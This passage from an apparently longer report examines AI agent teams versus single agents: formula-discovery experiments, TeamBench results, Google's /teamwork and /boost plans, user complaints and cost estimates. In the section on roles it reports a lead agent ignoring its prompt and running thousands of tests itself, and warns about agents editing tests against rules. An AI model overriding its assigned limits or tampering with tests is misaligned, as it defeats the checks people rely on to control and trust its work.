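where any bracket with a negative value counts as zero. With *U* = 10, *x*₁ = 6 and *x*₂ = 7, the last bracket is −3, so it counts as zero and the result is 100 − 16 − 9 = 75. Codex left out the rule about negative brackets, so its formula gives 84. It had tested only cases where the rule makes no difference.

Zhou and colleagues then set up teams of one lead agent and two research agents. The research agents looked for the formula in different ways, and the lead agent wrote its own test program and checked the result in new frequency ranges. A team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found the full formula in two rounds, and a team of Codex 5.5 agents did so in three. Both models had failed alone.

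Zhou and colleagues say that the teams used more computation than the single agents and that the experiment doesn't show which part of the set-up made the difference. They had also designed the teams after studying how single agents failed on this same problem. A good hint helped single agents almost as much as working in a team. Four of the six found the full formula when the prompt told them to expect a different polynomial in each range and to test both sides of every boundary.

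On a harder version of the problem, Zhou and colleagues tried four set-ups once each. A single agent failed, and so did a lead agent with one research agent. Both teams with two research agents succeeded, including one with a separate verifier. With one research agent, the lead agent had to choose in each round between extending the formula and gathering evidence against it. A second research agent let the team do both at once. This is a plausible advantage of a team, but four runs with different budgets can't show how often it matters.

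Agents don't always keep to their roles. In the team with a verifier, the lead agent was prompted to leave the checking to the verifier, but it ran 5,733 tests itself. These extra tests did no harm, but a Worker that ignores a rule against editing tests could do a lot of harm.

### Which jobs suit a team?

In Google's review of old runs for /boost, successive revision worked better than parallel agents on tightly connected code. Suppose ten agents each write a function that uses the same date format, and one agent changes the format while the others are still writing code for the old one. The team discovers the conflict only when it combines the functions. A single agent writing the functions one after another can use the new format in each function that follows the change.

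Cornelißen gives no figures for this finding. A review of old runs is also weaker evidence than an experiment, because users may have chosen parallel agents for the harder jobs. But the finding is more believable because Google had little reason to look for a result that makes its large teams less attractive.

Yang and colleagues' results on theorems also favour revision in most cases. With GPT-5.5, at least one of ten separate attempts succeeded on 7.0% of the theorems, while one run with ten rounds of revision proved 11.3%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was an exception. At its "high" setting, the separate attempts proved 14.6% and the revised run 9.3%. The best way to use a given budget can therefore depend on the model.

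In a December 2025 study of how agent systems scale, Google researchers similarly found that teams did better than single agents on tasks that split into independent parts and worse on tasks whose steps depend on one another. They used models from 2025, so the size of these effects may differ with Gemini 4. Newer models may coordinate better, but they may also need less help from a team.

*TeamBench*, by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), provides some evidence for the second possibility. It runs the same models alone and in teams with separate roles. Among the top eight models on its May 2026 leaderboard, the four that scored at least 27.8% alone changed by between −5.6 and +2.2 points when run as a full team. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 1.1 points. The four models that scored 13.3% or less alone gained between 12 and 20 points.

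This pattern is uncertain because a few low scores may reflect problems with the single-agent set-up. GPT-5.4 scored 12.2% alone, for example, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 33.3%. Including a checker didn't always help. GPT-5.4's team scored 27.8% with its checker and 34.4% without it, while Claude Haiku 4.5's team scored 28.9% with its checker and 1.1% without it.

A team is therefore most promising for a job that a single agent often fails, that has parts with few connections, and that comes with a reliable test. Converting 200 loosely connected modules with a good test suite is one example. /boost is probably a better choice for a bug in one data structure that the whole program uses. A research proof is somewhere in between. Agents can explore different strategies independently, but the lemmas of the chosen proof depend on one another, and a wrong proof can be hard to recognise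 without Lean.

### Plans, quotas and the offer to academics

At first, the preview required Google's Ultra plan. The Australian customer in *The /teamwork-preview slash command* wondered whether that meant a plan that cost 345 Australian dollars a month. By June, any paid plan was enough.

In November, it was less clear which plan customers needed for /teamwork or /boost. Cornelißen found no answer in Google's announcement or on its pricing page. Antigravity itself has a free version with tight limits, and the AI Pro and AI Ultra subscriptions offer larger quotas. Companies can buy access through Google Cloud from $30 per user per month. Anyone subscribing just for these commands may want to check this first.

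A larger quota doesn't guarantee a particular number of finished projects, because similar-sounding jobs can use very different numbers of tokens. Google's documentation lists `/usage` for tracking model quotas and `/credits` for tracking AI credits in the command-line program. A cautious user could run a small part of a job first to see how much it uses.

Each of the 10,000 free six-month places for academics is worth about 2,070 Australian dollars, if the Australian customer meant the highest tier. The offer could produce much better evidence about /teamwork, especially if the researchers also report the problems their teams failed to solve.

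### What users have reported

Complaints on Google's developer forum describe individual experiences, and satisfied users have less reason to post. Some of the complaints are about access. During the preview, several people found that the command had stopped working because Antigravity couldn't find a model for the agents it was supposed to start. A Google representative asked them for their logs. A business customer with an Ultra account reported that the command wasn't available.

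Other complaints are about wasted work, like the June report of a team that spent most of its time running tests and second-guessing itself. A user in *Antigravity 2.0..... lackluster?*, an undated thread about the version released in May, had expected agents to divide a job cleverly among themselves. The user posted an analysis of a session in which Gemini 3.5 Flash opened files 160 times but wrote to them only twice, started over at least four times and kept rereading the same files. The session may not have used /teamwork, but the same behaviour in a large team could use up a quota quickly.

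### What a project costs

According to Cornelißen, Google doesn't give the cost of any November project in tokens or money. The operating system from May took a 12-hour run and cost $916.92 at list prices. At the same hourly rate, the two-week conversion of Zircon would have cost about $26,000. This estimate is rough because the Zircon team used a different model and may have had many more or fewer agents.

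OpenAI has published a little more about its costs. Willison (2026) reports that it spent less than $2,000 at list prices on each of ten mathematical problems its model solved, but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had failed on 19 problems for every one it solved, the cost per solution would have been up to $40,000. The same question applies to Google's results.

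Very large teams can cost far more. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote some 130 billion tokens. An outside estimate is that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars for this, though OpenAI's own computing cost may have been much lower.

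The time people spend checking agents' work can cost more than the computing. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran their own groups of agents on research problems for a few weeks and estimate that fully reviewing the output would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, conducted by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend over a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

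Reading Zircon's new code would take about 2,700 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $270,000, roughly ten times the estimated $26,000 for computing. A company that trusts its tests enough to read only the riskiest tenth would pay about as much for the review as for the agents.
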